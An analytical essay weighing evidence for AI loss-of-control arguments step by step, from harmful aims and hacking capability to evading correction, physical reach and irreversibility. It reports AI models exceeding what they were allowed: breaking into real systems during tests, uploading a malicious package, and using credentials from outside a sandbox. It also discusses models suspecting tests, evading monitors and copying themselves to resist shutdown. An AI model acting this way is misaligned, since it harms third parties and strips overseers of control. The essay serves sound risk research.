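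Validation seems the hardest of these problems, because the models are needed before the data arrive. The participants suggested checking parts of a model instead, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate. A model can also be useful when its total is wrong, which is much the same lesson reactor engineers learned from WASH-1400. If two models give very different figures for the damage but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in both, a government can act on that result.

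### Few models of the danger people discuss most

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* observed in 2025 that discussions of sudden loss of control tend not to produce concrete scenarios or risk models. People who worry about it mostly focus on preventing superintelligence or aligning it, so what an unaligned superintelligence would do next can seem irrelevant. The paper had to base its own flowchart of this danger on a fictional story.

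Carlucci and colleagues give reasons that apply even to people who want to build such a model. Cybersecurity has a standard public catalogue of the steps attackers take, but no similar catalogue exists for loss of control. No such catastrophe has happened before. Tests of what AI systems are inclined to do, rather than what they can do, are too immature to supply reliable numbers.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) partly fills the gap. It plots 12 scenarios and distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm, but less than a national emergency. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, though doing so may require enormous sacrifices. Strict loss of control is severe and extremely hard to end. Many arguments about AI begin with examples of deviation and end with strict loss of control, so they need evidence that the first can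 turn into the second.

There is no accepted model of the whole path, so the best available check is to examine each step separately. A typical argument has five steps: an AI system has a harmful aim, it is capable enough to act on that aim, it evades correction, it gains the means to act in the physical world, and the result is irreversible.

### A harmful aim

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would make loss of control more likely, such as deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it did so completely, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They called the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality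 of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely.

Deception had the broadest support, but it was often unclear whether a model meant to deceive or was following a pattern that the artificial setting suggested. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

A year later, evidence emerged from outside the laboratory. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned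 because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

Unlike the earlier studies, these break-ins show misaligned behaviour with real victims. They are much weaker evidence that the models had a harmful aim. The testers had asked the models to break into computers, and the models kept going after they should have stopped. This fits Boaz Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. Anthropic did not find that any model aimed to gain power or hurt anyone.

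A proponent could fairly reply that Nate Soares's argument requires only indifference, and that a system shows something like indifference when it disregards signs that it is harming real people. But the argument also requires the system to have a goal large enough to make it want most of the world's resources, and a hacking exercise doesn't give it such a goal.

### Capability

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. This one imitates a company with strong defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The two OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

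The change was also strikingly fast. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this range, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026. Arguments based on the limits of AI hacking in 2025 need revision.

The test still leaves out much of what an attacker would face. No defenders were working on the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. A real company might notice the intrusion and disconnect its machines. Hacking is also only one of the abilities that a takeover would require. The test does not weaken Heidy Khlaaf's point that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet.

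Other abilities might follow if AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best outside evidence on this. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, but the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

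This measures something that people making these arguments in the 2010s could only predict. But doubling the pace once does not show that it will double again. Success is also easiest to check on well-specified tasks, so progress on them may be weaker evidence of progress in judgement, persuasion or long-term planning. Other researchers can't fully examine the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up too.

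Five days later Anthropic said it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company's forecast about its own systems deserves attention because the company knows more about them than anyone else, but the forecast could still be wrong.

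### Evading correction

People can correct a system only if they notice what it is doing. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins. That counts against the idea that today's models routinely hide their misbehaviour, though these models had been told that breaking in was their job and may have had no reason to hide it.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) looks at this step more directly. The researchers scored 13 leading models on a measure meant to predict loss of control, then put them in contained scenarios, five in each of four areas of risk, where a model might pursue a misaligned objective while trying to evade monitoring. Models with higher scores failed more often, and the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84 (1 would be perfect).

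If that result holds up, developers could use such a score as an early warning. As the paper acknowledges, nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, so the score only predicts failure in one set of tests from behaviour in another. A model that behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested could mislead the experimenters in both sets. Thirteen models is also a small sample, particularly if several come from the same company and share much of their training.

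In November 2026 findings reported by Help Net Security, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain an AI system, the model still used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. Developers can evidently reduce this kind of misbehaviour a great deal from one version to the next, which supports the view of Matthew Barnett and his co-authors that ordinary trial and error works.

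Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The improvement from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. In the Bayesian example, this distinction corresponds to whether a system with a hidden aim passes the test 20% or 90% of the time.

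The 96% figure does not show that the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might suspect a test just as often in ordinary conversations. If it did, it would have no way to save its bad behaviour for the right moment. Researchers would need to compare the rates of suspicion in tests and in real work. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible" on the evidence up to mid-2025. They relied mainly on tests of self-knowledge, so the newer figure doesn't directly contradict their rating. It does suggest that the rating is already out of date, as they warned could happen.

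None of this is evidence that an AI system can resist people who are determined to switch it off. To do that, it would probably have to copy itself to computers that its makers don't control. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies of this ability that met their criteria, and their results conflicted. A clear answer would be more useful than another benchmark score, and both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration also wanted one.

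### Physical reach

All four 2026 results concern software. An AI that breaks into a company's network might be able to interrupt its deliveries or stop its machines, and SaferAI's nine scenarios include attacks on infrastructure. But in those scenarios, people carry out the attack with AI's help, and SaferAI measures the loss in dollars.

Two of RAND's requirements for extinction, control of key physical systems and the ability to carry on without people, are far more demanding. A hacking test has almost no bearing on the second. Evidence for that would come from robotics and industry, such as how long a power station or a chip factory could run with nobody inside. A proponent can plausibly argue that robotics will advance too if AI speeds up research in general, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not how fast anyone can build and install machines.

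An AI might also get physical work done by paying or deceiving people, as Thomas Larsen suggests. The persuasion experiments in Uuk and colleagues' review covered only narrow settings, and changing a stranger's mind is much easier than getting a large workforce to build something dangerous without asking questions.

### Irreversibility

People discovered the 2026 break-ins, investigated them and published their findings. On the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, these incidents look like deviations. They show that safeguards can fail, but that companies could recover from these failures.

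This step is difficult to test because an experiment has to end with the experimenters in control, so it can never contain an example of permanent loss of control. Uuk and colleagues similarly think that responsible researchers may never be able to produce highly realistic tests for the most dangerous properties, so a lack of strong evidence can't show that the danger is absent. They are right, and it would be unfair to demand such tests from proponents, but this argument isn't positive evidence of the danger either.

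EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* instead models the process as a race between AI systems' ability to evade monitoring and people's ability to monitor them. People increasingly depend on AI to build the monitors. If people fall behind, the AI systems stop cooperating, which makes the monitors worse and puts people further behind, until the loss of control becomes stable. If people stay ahead, AI's help with monitoring keeps them ahead.

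The feedback loop explains why people could not simply catch up later, which many arguments leave out. It is the kind of model that Tyler Cowen asked for in 2023, but its result depends on quantities that nobody has measured, which was also his complaint about the simulation he was shown. Some of these quantities could be measured in principle. For example, a company could track whether its monitors catch planted misbehaviour by its newest system more or less often each year. Even a stable loss of control over AI systems might be reversed by cruder means, such as cutting the power.

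### Where the evidence stops

Only capability now has strong direct evidence, mainly for attacks on computer networks. Researchers have direct evidence of mild forms of harmful aims and of evading correction, such as recklessness on an assigned task and suspicion of being tested. An argument for catastrophe has to extrapolate from these to a lasting aim that conflicts with human survival and to successful resistance against people trying to stop the system. Physical reach requires a longer extrapolation, from software to factories, and there is almost no evidence on whether an AI could do without people. There is also almost no evidence of any kind for irreversibility.

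The evidence also comes from different systems. OpenAI's models took over the institute's network, Anthropic assessed the recklessness of its own Claude models, and a later Claude model often suspected it was being tested. An argument that combines these findings works only if one system, or a group of systems working together, has all of the dangerous properties at once. That is a reasonable worry because the companies train their models in broadly similar ways, but none of these tests has found such a system or group.
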